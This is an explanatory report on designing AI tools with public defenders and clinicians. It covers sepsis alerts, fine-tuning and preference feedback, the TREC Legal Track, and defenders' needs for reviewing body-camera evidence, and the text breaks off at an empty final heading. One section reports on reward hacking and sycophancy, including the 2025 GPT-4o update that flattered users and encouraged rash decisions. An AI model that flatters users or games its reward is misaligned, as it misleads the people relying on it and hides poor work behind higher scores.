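# Designing AI tools with public defenders and clinicians, and training models on their feedback

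## What practitioners can change in an AI system

Lawyers and clinicians in public services increasingly work with AI tools that search evidence, draft reports or warn of danger. Some developers build these tools with practitioners, the professionals whose work the tools should support, such as public defenders and radiologists. Developers may ask them for anything from a half-hour interview to thousands of judgments used in training.

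Practitioners can give feedback on a tool in an interview or supply data that helps change the model itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians about a software module that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. An emergency physician told them that anyone who relied on the module would usually be three to four hours behind the doctors' own diagnosis. A radiologist might instead compare two machine-written drafts of a report on the same chest X-ray and mark one as better. Together with many others, that mark can be used in training to change the model's weights, the numbers inside a model that determine what it produces.

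The physician's complaint can change the system only through its designers, who must decide how to respond. Zhang and colleagues designed a new screen that shows how a patient's risk may develop over the next four hours. They also replaced the prediction model, because rearranging the display could not have made the old warnings earlier. Still, the physician's feedback was broader than the radiologist's, because it questioned whether the warning was useful at all, while the radiologist can only say which draft is better.

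### Participatory design and its degrees

Participatory design means designing a system with its future users, who have some say over the result. It grew out of Scandinavian labour politics. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to examine computers from the workers' side, and the resulting project ran from January 1971 to the summer of 1973 (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994, *User Participation*). *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Terje Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major Norwegian research project that a union had run without the employers. The project produced textbooks, training courses and agreements on technology. Swedish and Danish unions soon had similar projects.

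Some of this influence had legal force. Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design* that a 1975 Norwegian collective agreement let unions appoint "data shop stewards" to deal with new computer systems. A 1977 Swedish law required employers to negotiate before any major change in production. But if the talks failed, the employer decided alone, and many union members were disappointed.

The unions also found that they had limited influence when bargaining over technology that others had designed. In the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, printers and computer scientists set out to design their own newspaper software. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, stresses that the unions wanted technology that would preserve skilled work, while companies mostly wanted efficiency. Formal diagrams meant little to the printers, so the team built mock-ups, with paper boxes standing in for a mouse and a laser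 printer, and the printers used them to demonstrate how they worked. A few newspapers tested a pilot version, but the vendor ran short of money and no newspaper adopted the system for regular use. The Florence project (1984–1987) took a similar approach with nurses, and the hospital kept using its pilot system after the project ended.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig nonetheless doubt that either project made work more democratic, since each served one occupation. They think UTOPIA helped the printers at the expense of lower-status typists, most of whom were women. A tool that suits doctors may likewise make work for other staff. At the hospital that Zhang and colleagues studied, nurses had to acknowledge each sepsis alert and record a response.

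How much say users get varies widely. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a scale from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts X-ray reports. It could consult its radiologists by asking which of several layouts they prefer, then make the decision itself. It could also hold co-design sessions, where radiologists and developers sketch new options together. It would share the decision if the radiologists could also settle what the software is for and reject it.

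Practitioners can rarely rule out AI altogether. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described their AI projects as participatory. Participants could shape the user interface in all 80 projects, but they had a say in the model itself, such as its inputs or decision thresholds, in only eight. They could not rule out AI in any of the projects, because each had begun as an AI project.

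Contributing to a model's weights does not by itself give practitioners more power over the system. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) classifies the usual ranking of paired outputs as consultation, because the developers set the goal and the people who rank have only "a single lever". By this definition, a radiologist who marks the better of two drafts changes the model but has only been consulted. Suresh and colleagues doubt that any community can meaningfully shape a general-purpose model meant to serve everyone. They see more room for influence in individual applications, and in infrastructure and rules that a whole field such as clinical care could share.

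### How training changes a model

Most current tools start from a base model, which a company has trained on enormous amounts of text and often images. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can draft a report when given a chest X-ray and an instruction to describe it. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, which training adjusts slightly, over and over.

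Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialized set of examples. A developer might collect several thousand X-rays, each paired with the report a radiologist originally wrote. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights so that its text comes closer to the radiologist's. The model learns by imitation, so someone must already have written good answers.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score a model's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The developer gives the model a request, rates its responses, and updates the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating, called the reward, may come from a person, a formula, or a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

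Such predictions are based on preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better. Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, note that developers can skip the second model and train on the pairs directly. Either way, each pair carries little information. A radiologist may prefer a draft because it mentions a hairline fracture or because it is shorter, and the training procedure receives the same signal in both cases. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, make this objection to yes-or-no votes in general. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a model learned more from feedback on particular components than from a verdict on the whole output.

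### Six routes from feedback to system

Practitioners can contribute their judgment to an AI system at six points. These points differ most in what remains of that contribution when a newer model replaces the old one, which may happen every year or so with commercial models. The rubric in the last row of the table is a list of weighted criteria that experts write for scoring an answer.

| Route | What the practitioner supplies | What changes technically | When a new model arrives |
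|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | A view of which work needs help, if any does | The purpose, and with it the data and the measure of success | The choice stands until someone reopens it |
| Interface | Complaints, sketches, knowledge of the working day | The software around the model: what appears, where and when | Most of it stays, provided the new model gives the same kind of output |
| Prompt and alert thresholds | Wording, rules, a tolerable rate of false alarms | The instructions sent with each request, or the score that triggers a warning | The text carries over but needs retesting; the threshold needs resetting |
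| Test set | Realistic cases, right answers, criteria | Nothing in the model; developers learn where it fails and can choose another | The tests apply at once |
| Training examples | Reference reports, corrected drafts, labels | The weights, through fine-tuning | The adjusted weights go; the examples can serve again |
| Reward | Scores, preference pairs or a rubric | The weights, through reinforcement learning | The adjusted weights go; old pairs may fit the new model's output badly, while a rubric can score any answer |

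The choice of task matters most, but practitioners seldom make it. The clinicians in the sepsis study had many complaints, and Zhang and colleagues traced the deepest one to the task. The module gave a diagnosis, which the doctors considered their own job. They wanted help deciding which laboratory tests to order. The new prototype, SepsisLab, therefore ranks the five missing tests that would most reduce the uncertainty of its prediction. In public services, an agency may settle the task by buying a tool before any practitioner hears of it. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) observe that most public agencies cannot build AI systems themselves and buy them from vendors. They suggest that agencies write participation into the contract, for example by requiring the vendor to hold co-design sessions.

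Interface changes take less work than retraining a model, and they can matter more than they appear to. The old sepsis module already displayed the factors behind each score, but so deep in the menus that only one of the six clinicians knew the display existed. Designers could move such a display without retraining the model.

An alert threshold is a single number that a developer can change in minutes, but judging where to set it is hard. A low threshold misses few cases but produces many false alarms, which lead to alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings because too many of them are unimportant. One physician in the sepsis study estimated that an emergency room already has more than 20 interruptions an hour. Only people who do the work can say how many more they would tolerate to catch one extra case. Their answer still applies when the model changes, but developers have to set the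 threshold again, because a score of 60 from the new model may correspond to a quite different risk.

The evidence is mixed on whether prompts written for one model work on another. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the firm Tursio had to rework its prompts for a new model release. The first attempt took a couple of months. A fixed routine of running tests, rewriting the prompts that failed and testing again cut this to a couple of weeks. By contrast, *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports a move from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in which the old prompt did surprisingly well, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved on it. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that prompts tuned on one model can help others solve chess puzzles, though how much they help depends on the model that receives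 them. A public defender's instruction to quote the page number with every finding will probably carry over to a new model, but only a test can establish whether that model follows it as reliably.

Practitioners can help write the tests used to evaluate a model, and developers can reuse those tests when the model changes. Wang and colleagues worked with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who bring together people who did harm and people who suffered it. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners, held a group session with six, and used the results to write twelve questions for judging a model's answer, such as whether it avoids the language of punishment. In the planned evaluation, annotators will choose between pairs of answers and rate each answer on the values these questions reflect. The team intends to test increasingly complex models and adopt the simplest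 one that satisfies the community. The project is unfinished, but its criteria don't depend on a particular model. Mushkani (2026) generalizes the idea in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, after reviewing four urban planning projects whose records rarely linked a contribution to a specific change in the system. Mushkani proposes turning participants' concerns into tests that developers rerun on every release, so that they notice if an improvement has been lost.

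Changes to a model's weights are the deepest kind, but in one respect the least durable, because they are made to a particular version of the model. When a developer updates a base model, add-on modules trained for the old version lose much of their performance on the new one, according to *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025), which proposes a way of training modules that avoids most of the loss. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) takes the changes that fine-tuning made to one version and adds them to the next, often with results close to a fresh round of training. Both methods require access to the weights, which a hospital or law office that rents a model over the internet does not have, so it depends on the vendor's schedule. OpenAI lists GPT-5.1 among the models it will shut down on April 1, 2027, and fine-tuned versions of the listed models will shut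 down on the same schedule as their base models. The company is also closing its fine-tuning service. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on its developer forum, one customer asks whether the money spent on a tuned model is now lost. Practitioners who spend weeks correcting drafts or marking pairs should make sure that their organization keeps the files.

### Why a higher score may not mean better work

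In reinforcement learning, the reward is the only measure of how well a model does the task. If high-scoring outputs share some feature, training makes that feature more common, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Suppose tired radiologists tend to prefer drafts that sound confident. A model trained on their ratings can then score higher by leaving out expressions of doubt, even if it finds no more fractures than before.

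In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the votes probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

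None of the tests before the launch measured flattery. Most automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version appeared to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes used in the reward, so it was unlikely to reveal problems with those votes. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results, decided to launch, and later called that the wrong decision. Late on the Sunday after the launch, staff rewrote the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the old model, which took about a day.

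The episode involved ordinary users, who could tell whether an answer pleased them but often not whether it was right. A radiologist can check a draft against the image, so an agreeable but wrong draft should be less likely to win an expert's approval. But experts also get tired and have stylistic preferences, and a reward based on their choices will reflect both.

### Four outcomes that studies confuse

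A claim that a tool "works" can refer to practitioners' satisfaction with it, its adoption, the accuracy of its output, or its benefit to the people the service exists for. Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, call satisfaction "acceptability" and distinguish it from adoption, meaning the intention, decision or action to use something. Accuracy means, for example, that a patient with a sepsis warning has sepsis, or that a draft describes what is on the X-ray. *Implementation research in Primary Care (Part 2)* counts health status, function and symptoms among the outcomes that matter for benefit to patients. For a public defender's client, the benefit might be a dismissed charge or fewer days in jail.

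Recorded use, accuracy and clinicians' satisfaction do not establish that a tool helps patients. Hospital policy required staff to respond to every alert from the sepsis module, so a usage log would have recorded steady adoption, even though the clinicians Zhang and colleagues interviewed said they ignored the score. A warning that arrived after treatment had begun could be accurate and still not help the patient. Six clinicians who tried the SepsisLab prototype were keen to use it in their daily work, which is evidence of satisfaction and intention to adopt it, but the evaluation did not show whether any patient would receive antibiotics sooner.

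The old arguments for participation also concern different outcomes. Bjerknes and Bratteteig cite a list of reasons from 1977. One is that users' knowledge should make a system fit the work, which is a prediction about accuracy and benefit. Another is that involvement should give people realistic expectations and lower their resistance. This is a prediction about adoption, and it could come true for a bad tool as well as a good one. The remaining reason is that employees have a right to take part in decisions affecting their work, which does not depend on any measurement of the software.

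Researchers have mostly measured the outcomes that are easiest to ask about. Proctor and colleagues reviewed 400 studies of new practices, mainly in health care, and found that 52% examined acceptability and about 27% examined adoption. Few tested whether greater acceptability or adoption led to better services or better health.

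## Lawyers guiding document search: the TREC Legal Track

From 2006 to 2011, lawyers and computer scientists in the United States took part in the Legal Track, a research competition on finding the documents relevant to a lawsuit from among millions of others. The track was part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where the National Institute of Standards and Technology compares search methods on shared data. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) examines the track as a case of participatory design, although the track's organizers never used that term. It draws on the track's archive and interviews with people who had coordinated it, so its account depends heavily on the organizers' view.

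In an American civil lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, a process called discovery. When the government sued the tobacco company Philip Morris, 25 archivists and lawyers spent six months reading about 200,000 White House emails that a keyword search had flagged. They had no time to check even a sample of the other 19.8 million records. Jason Baron, a lawyer and director of litigation at the National Archives, worried most about relevant documents the keywords had missed. He suggested the track to TREC as a way to test better methods.

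### How the interactive task worked

In 2008 the organizers redesigned one part of the competition, the interactive task, to resemble a law firm's dealings with a search company. Oard, Hedin and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, describe the steps:

1. Lawyers wrote a fictional complaint and several requests for documents. One request asked for everything about marketing cigarettes in shops.
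2. For each request, a senior lawyer acting as "Topic Authority" decided what counted as relevant. The decision could include strategy, since a lawyer may read a request broadly to avoid a dispute or narrowly to disclose no more than necessary.
3. Each team could question this lawyer for up to ten hours, by phone or email, or by sending sample documents.
4. The team labelled every document in the collection as relevant or not. In 2008 there were 6.9 million.
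5. The organizers drew a sample, which included documents that no team had selected. Volunteer reviewers, mostly law students, judged it using the lawyer's guidance.
6. Teams could appeal against judgments that contradicted this guidance, and the lawyer made the final decision.

From the final judgments, the organizers estimated each team's recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, and its precision, the share of its selected documents that were relevant. They combined the two into one score:

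F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

F1 is low if either recall or precision is low. On the shop marketing request, the search firm H5 had 62.4% recall and 81.0% precision, for an F1 of 70.5%. The University of Pittsburgh had almost the same precision, 80.4%, but found only 2.6% of the relevant documents, so its F1 was 5.1%. A lawyer who must produce "all" documents on a subject could not use such a result.

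### Did more contact bring better results?

H5 spent 485 minutes with the lawyer on that request. The University at Buffalo spent 105 minutes and reached an F1 of 11.3%, Clearwell Systems spent 55 and reached 25.8%, and Pittsburgh spent five. Across the seven results that teams submitted that year, Oard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.927 between minutes and F1, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Without H5's result, the correlation falls to about 0.08.

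Teams that spent about an hour with the lawyer could also do badly. On a request about advertising restrictions, two teams spent 60 and 75 minutes with the lawyer and neither reached an F1 above 3.1%, while a pool of searches by people who had never spoken to the lawyer reached 32.1%.

In the 2009 task, eleven teams searched emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, reports the teams' scores and the time they used. The table leaves out a seventh request because the organizers considered its scores unreliable. Teams had appealed so few judgments on it that many errors probably remained.

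| Request | Team | Minutes with lawyer | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Waterloo | 97 | 78 | 91 | 84 |
| | Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop | 67 | 20 | 69 | 32 |
| | Clearwell | 152 | 49 | 22 | 30 |
| | Pittsburgh | 33 | 17 | 12 | 14 |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Waterloo | 132 | 67 | 88 | 76 |
| | Clearwell | 432 | 58 | 66 | 62 |
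| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 85 | 87 | 69 | 77 |
| | ZL Technologies, all mailboxes | 54 | 18 | 90 | 29 |
| | Buffalo | 25 | 59 | 11 | 19 |
| | ZL Technologies, selected mailboxes | 54 | 3 | 61 | 6 |
| Destruction of documents | H5 | 500 | 76 | 84 | 80 |
| | Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop | 0 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| | Applied Discovery | 105 | 31 | 8 | 12 |
| Energy schedules and bids | Equivio | 735 | 46 | 92 | 61 |
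| | Clearwell | 600 | 67 | 32 | 43 |
| | Integreon | 225 | 29 | 25 | 27 |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 295 | 76 | 91 | 83 |
| | Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop | 132 | 77 | 83 | 80 |
| | Equivio | 278 | 48 | 73 | 58 |
| | Logik | 0 | 54 | 18 | 27 |

(Teams had 14 hours instead of ten for the request about energy schedules, because they had struggled to get the information they needed.)

On four of the six requests, the team that spent the most time with the lawyer also had the highest F1. But the correlation between time and F1 across all 20 results was only 0.424, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.022 to 0.730, so there may have been no relationship. The University of Waterloo got the best score in the table after 97 minutes with the lawyer. On the accounting request, it beat Clearwell with less than a third of Clearwell's time.

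Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because the teams chose how much to ask. A careful team may ask more questions and also search better. Waterloo scored at least 76% on all four of its requests, which suggests its skill or method mattered a good deal. Oard and colleagues acknowledge that companies and universities brought different resources to the task. Some requests were also easier than others. The team from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop, for example, scored 80% on football but no more than 32% on its other two requests in the table.

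In 2009, teams that appealed a larger share of their disagreements with the reviewers also gained more from appeals. A team that understood the lawyer well could find more relevant documents and also spot more of the reviewers' mistakes, so good contact with the lawyer may have raised its measured score in both ways.

The seven lawyers who served as Topic Authorities in 2009 published their reflections through the TREC Legal Track, and agreed that the quality of a team's contact with them mattered more than the quantity. They found it easier to rule on a particular document than on a category in the abstract. They also praised teams whose successive questions made them define relevance more and more precisely. Other teams never asked about borderline cases. The lawyers' explanation seems plausible and fits Waterloo's results, but they were judging from memory and nobody measured the quality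 of the questions.

### How a lawyer's judgments train a classifier

Teams in the interactive task could search however they liked. One approach, technology-assisted review, uses a lawyer's judgments on a small part of the collection to train a classifier, a program that then sorts the remaining documents into categories. Continuous active learning repeats a cycle in which the program ranks the unread documents, the lawyer judges those at the top, and the program retrains on all the judgments so far.

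Suppose a company has 10,000 emails, of which 100 concern a secret loan. A lawyer searches for "loan", reads 20 emails and marks eight as relevant. Several of the eight mention "Falcon", the code name of the deal, and few of the other 12 do. A classifier trained on these marks gives "Falcon" a positive weight, so emails containing it move up the ranking even if they never use "loan". The lawyer reads the top 50 and finds 35 relevant ones. After retraining, the next four batches of 50 contain 30, 17, five and one. The lawyer has read 270 emails and found 96 of the 100.

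In a real case, the lawyer doesn't know that there are 100 relevant emails. The falling yield is a sign that few remain, and the lawyer can also check a random sample of the unread emails. But with four relevant emails left among 9,730, a sample of 500 would probably contain none, so it could not show that the search was complete.

The program selects the documents the lawyer reads because it would learn little from random ones. Hedin and colleagues estimated that about 1,500 of the 569,034 Enron messages were relevant to the request about prepaid deals, so a thousand messages picked at random would include about three relevant ones.

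In 2010 TREC tested a simpler version, in which teams received a fixed set of judged documents and ranked the whole collection once. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues report in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* that the best system put 49.8% of the relevant documents in the top 3% of its ranking. A lawyer would have had to read the top 30% to find 84.3% of them. The last relevant documents take by far the most reading to find, and a later TREC competition concentrated on them. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, describe its aim as getting as close as practicable to 100% recall, with a person judging documents during the search.

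By 2011 the lawyer's contribution had changed, and teams could ask for up to 1,000 relevance judgments per request, according to NIST's *Overview*. Some teams built their rankings from these judgments alone. Judgments are easy to feed into a classifier, and New Jersey's public defenders have since supplied them for their own search tool. But a judgment carries less information than an explanation. One request in 2008 was for documents about payments to foreign officials, and it didn't specify whether lawful payments counted. A lawyer could settle that in one sentence on the phone, but a classifier would have to infer the rule from many marked examples.

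### The comparison with manual review

In the 2009 appeals, the Topic Authorities reported "many flagrant errors" by the human reviewers. This cast doubt on lawyers' long-held belief that other methods should be measured against a person reading every document. One reviewer, who had apparently misunderstood the assignment, marked 64% of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches for that request. The organizers discarded the batch.

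Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used the 2009 data to compare H5 and Waterloo with the reviewers. They concluded that both teams did better than the reviewers would have by reading the entire collection. The two teams' five results in the table average 77% recall and 85% precision, although people examined only a small fraction of the documents.

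The article is good evidence that reading every document does not guarantee the best result, but it does not establish that technology-assisted review usually does better than manual review. H5 and Waterloo were the strongest teams, and most of the others did far worse. Grossman and Cormack estimated the results of a full manual review from the reviewers' work on samples, since no one read the whole collection by hand. The reviewers were law students and contract lawyers, so the comparison is little evidence of how a small group of specialists who know the case would do.

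The appeals also favoured the teams. H5 and Waterloo contested between 56% and 98% of their disagreements with the reviewers, depending on the request, and won most of these appeals. Each successful appeal counted for the team and against the reviewer. If the team and the reviewer made the same mistake, nobody had a reason to appeal, so it stayed in the answer key. The researchers also weren't complete outsiders, since Cormack was a professor at Waterloo and Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the request on which H5 competed.

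### Courts and language models

In May 2008 Judge Paul Grimm wrote that the track could be expected to identify reliable and cost-effective methods, which would help a party defend its search as reasonable. In 2011 Judge Andrew Peck said that, if someone challenged such a method in court, he might be less interested in the science inside the software than in whether it had achieved "reasonably high recall and high precision". A year later, in *Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Peck cited the 2011 article when he explained that a review should aim for better recall and precision than the alternative, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. Grossman and Cormack reproduce the passage in *Selected Court Citations*.

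Litigants first used technology-assisted review in a civil case in 2012. By 2022, according to Delgado and colleagues, it had spread through the US civil courts, and litigators there needed to know enough about it to advise clients and defend their choice before a judge. The track had given both professions a common vocabulary for those arguments.

By 2025, lawyers could also use large language models for this work. These can apply a written definition of relevance without first learning from hundreds of judged documents, so the lawyer writes a prompt instead of labeling training examples. If the lawyer adds that lawful payments count as relevant, the model can apply that instruction to every document. This resembles the phone call of 2008, except that a language model may not ask about a borderline case the lawyer has forgotten. Peck's test still makes sense because it concerns the output.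 A lawyer can judge a random sample of the documents the model rejected and estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

### Why participation was workable here

People who judge relevance separately often disagree. Grossman and Cormack cite an earlier TREC experiment in which three reviewers judged the same documents. Any two reviewers agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. The Legal Track resolved such disagreements by making one lawyer's view authoritative for each request. This was realistic because a senior lawyer must certify to the court that the response is complete and correct.

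The lawyer's authority mattered in practice because a team that misunderstood the lawyer lost points on the shared test. The ten-hour limit kept the work manageable for practising lawyers, who typically advised no more than four teams each. Most teams used less than half of their allotted time, and some Topic Authorities suggested a compulsory minimum.

Delgado and colleagues point to other favourable conditions that many public services lack. Litigators and computer scientists had similar professional standing, and the law already had rules for a proper document review. The lawyers' influence still had limits. They decided what the teams should look for and judged the results, but they did not always understand how a team had found its documents, and some doubted that they could have explained the process to a court. The track also needed years of work from many organizations. It had no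 dedicated role for people who might sue or be sued, although they too have a stake in which documents are found.

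## What public defenders ask of AI, and the problem of evidence review

In the United States, public defenders represent people who face criminal charges and cannot afford a lawyer. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) that states must provide a lawyer for these defendants. Some states employ defenders in public offices, while others pay private attorneys to take cases. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, cite an estimate that 5.6 million Americans rely on public defenders. They also cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county-based offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanors or 150 felonies per attorney per year. In New Orleans, individual defenders at one time had more than 19,000 misdemeanors a year, which left about seven minutes per client.

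The lawyers in the Legal Track could spend up to ten hours explaining a single request to a search team. Public defenders also have more evidence than they can read, but far less time to help build a tool to review it.

### How the interviews changed the question

Between March 2025 and March 2026, researchers at Princeton University held 14 interviews with 17 people who work or used to work in public defence. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, since updated) describes how they built the interviews around realistic cases. In one, police chase a car with a broken tail light, say they smell marijuana and search the car without a warrant. They find 50 grams of methamphetamine, which the driver says belongs to a friend. The body-camera audio has gaps at crucial moments of the search. The interviewers asked participants how they would approach the case and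 which steps would take longest.

The researchers had expected AI to be most useful for legal research. Their first interview script set aside 15 minutes for it and asked which search service a defender would open and what they would type. Early participants said that research was a fairly small part of their job. The team then rewrote the script to ask defenders to divide their time among five areas of work and to say what the researchers still misunderstood. By about the tenth participant, new interviews no longer changed the five areas. Sixteen of the 17 participants were eager to use AI to make sense of evidence.

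Practitioners in this study influenced the choice of task, which they seldom get to do. If the team had tested legal search tools as first planned, it could have collected plenty of useful feedback about a minor problem. But the researchers only consulted the participants and drew the conclusions themselves. The count of 16 is also weak evidence about defenders in general, because people who agree to an interview about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

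### Where defenders would use AI

| Area of work | Uses that participants would accept | What they would keep for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence investigation | Transcripts and summaries; finding key moments in video (8 people); removing duplicates or piecing records together (5) | Deciding what the evidence means, and checking the output against the original |
| Legal research and writing | Summaries and surveys of the law (8); a quick introduction to a new topic (8); editing | Reading the cited cases and doing most of the writing |
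| Client communication and support | Putting letters into plainer language or summarizing documents (4); charts of the legal process | Personal conversations and social work |
| Courtroom representation | Preparing cross-examinations; summarizing testimony | Live argument |
| Defence strategy | Brainstorming; comparing options; looking for weaknesses in the prosecution's case | The final decision, which depends partly on the client's wishes |

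Participants had practical reasons for these limits. A lawyer cannot stop mid-argument to check a suggestion, and some courts ban electronic devices. Strategy depends on local knowledge not found in court opinions, such as a particular judge's habits. A former defender explained that people charged with misdemeanors in Washington, D.C., have almost no incentive to plead guilty, because the immediate penalties are minor and a plea leaves a lasting record.

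Trust also affects what clients tell their lawyers. One state defender described a client whose father had routinely beaten the client's mother. If a judge learns of such a history, the sentencing range can fall from 5–10 years to 3–5 years. The defender doubted that people would tell a computer their "deepest, darkest secrets".

### Why defenders' feedback rarely reaches a model

Ten of the 17 participants had not used AI professionally. Cost was one reason. A state defender needed county approval for new technology, and a court-appointed private attorney could not even afford Westlaw, a standard legal database. Office rules ranged from avoiding everything except Westlaw and its competitor Lexis to general advice to be careful. Some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI, but one participant thought these orders were unenforceable because nobody agrees whether autocorrect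 counts.

Nine participants found the output unhelpful or unreliable. One said that legal AI products often cite real cases for principles those cases do not contain. This error is harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the case rather than just look it up.

Confidentiality was every participant's main concern. They would not enter anything that identified a client unless their office had approved the system or it had passed rigorous checks. Because a tool needs case details to be useful, one participant wanted a "closed universe", a system that no data could leave.

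Protective orders can bar defenders from using even an approved AI system. Prosecutors sometimes hand over unredacted bank records, or warrants that identify confidential informants, on condition that the material stays inside the office and nobody submits it to AI. The defender sees more of the evidence but cannot use AI on it, even for transcription.

These restrictions limit training even more. A defender's correction to an automatic transcript of a police interview would make a good training example, but only together with the recording, which contains the client's voice and words. A preference pair made of two case summaries would also contain details of the client's case. Models can memorize training data and reproduce it later. Cheong and colleagues also warn that material held by an AI company may lose its legal protection and become open to subpoenas or search warrants. *The Sixth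 Amendment in the Age of Data*, an essay proposing a video tool that would run inside defenders' offices, cites *USA v. Heppner*, in which a court held that attorney–client privilege did not cover AI-generated documents.

Even a simple rating can reveal part of the defence, as when a defender marks a 20-second clip as highly relevant. One participant called strategy "one of the most privileged pieces of information". The other obstacles also reduce feedback. An office that cannot afford a tool, or forbids it, will produce no corrections, and a lawyer with seven minutes per client will not use them to compare summaries.

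Feedback on tasks and interfaces is safer, since a request to show the time beside every search result reveals nothing about a client. An office could also fine-tune an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Cheong and colleagues think recent open models are good enough to sort and summarize evidence, and some run on ordinary laptops. But the office would need technical staff and perhaps new hardware, and it could hardly share the resulting model, which might reproduce clients' files. The system proposed in the essay avoids this risk by never retraining on client information, but this also means it would not learn from defenders' corrections.

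### Who had time to be interviewed

The Princeton team advertised widely and wrote to more than 150 attorneys, but few replied. The team could offer court-appointed private attorneys and law professors $50 an hour, but the university does not let its researchers pay government employees, and many defender offices forbid their staff to accept payment. Managers often expressed support, but only one office, a federal one, arranged interviews.

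The 17 participants were eight staff defenders, six law professors who had once been defenders, two court-appointed private attorneys and an investigator. The professors were especially responsive. Five of the six still supervised students in defender offices, so they knew current practice, but their concerns may differ from those of lawyers with full caseloads. The professors were particularly worried, for example, that AI would keep new lawyers from developing their skills.

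Defenders with the most cases are probably the least able to give up an unpaid hour. The interviews may therefore overestimate how much time lawyers would have to check a tool's output, and all the participants considered that checking essential. Payment may only partly solve this problem, since Jin and Salehi offered every participant a $25 gift card and also ended up with 17 people, 13 of them public defenders. Neither team interviewed defendants, and Jin and Salehi caution that lawyers' views cannot substitute for their clients' views.

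### What a defender needs from a body-camera tool

Body-camera footage takes a long time to watch, and most of it is irrelevant. A former defender gave the example of a 4 a.m. crime for which prosecutors might hand over 12 hours of video, about ten of them unrelated. An incident that once produced a single dashboard recording may now produce 12 streams. Defenders can use the police report to decide where to look, but it gives the officers' version of events.

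Participants most often asked for transcripts, because lawyers can read faster than they can listen. One participant wanted to know exactly when police gave the Miranda warning, which tells a suspect in custody about the rights to silence and a lawyer before questioning. Another had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Three participants worked in offices that already used commercial tools for such tasks. One said software had just saved two hours by showing where to fast-forward.

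Private defence lawyers face the same problem. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) describes a Wisconsin case in which police delivered 40 hours of video before a trial. AI helped the defence find evidence for a motion to dismiss that accused the police of acting in bad faith. *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) names finding relevant passages in body-camera video as another possible use of AI. Stammbach and Henderson also worked on a search tool built with New Jersey's public defenders.

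Defenders who search an AI transcript typically check each match against the recording. This catches false matches (precision) but not passages the tool missed (recall). Missed passages matter when, for example, a defender is checking whether police gave a Miranda warning. If police never gave it, the defender can ask a judge to exclude the suspect's answers. But when the software finds no warning, it may have missed one, so the defender has to go back to the recording.

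Cheong and colleagues note that checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, but checking whether AI found every important event in 200 hours of video is a very different task. A random sample of the footage would probably miss a single ten-second exchange, just as a random sample can miss the last few relevant emails in a document review.

### How one vendor uses defenders' feedback

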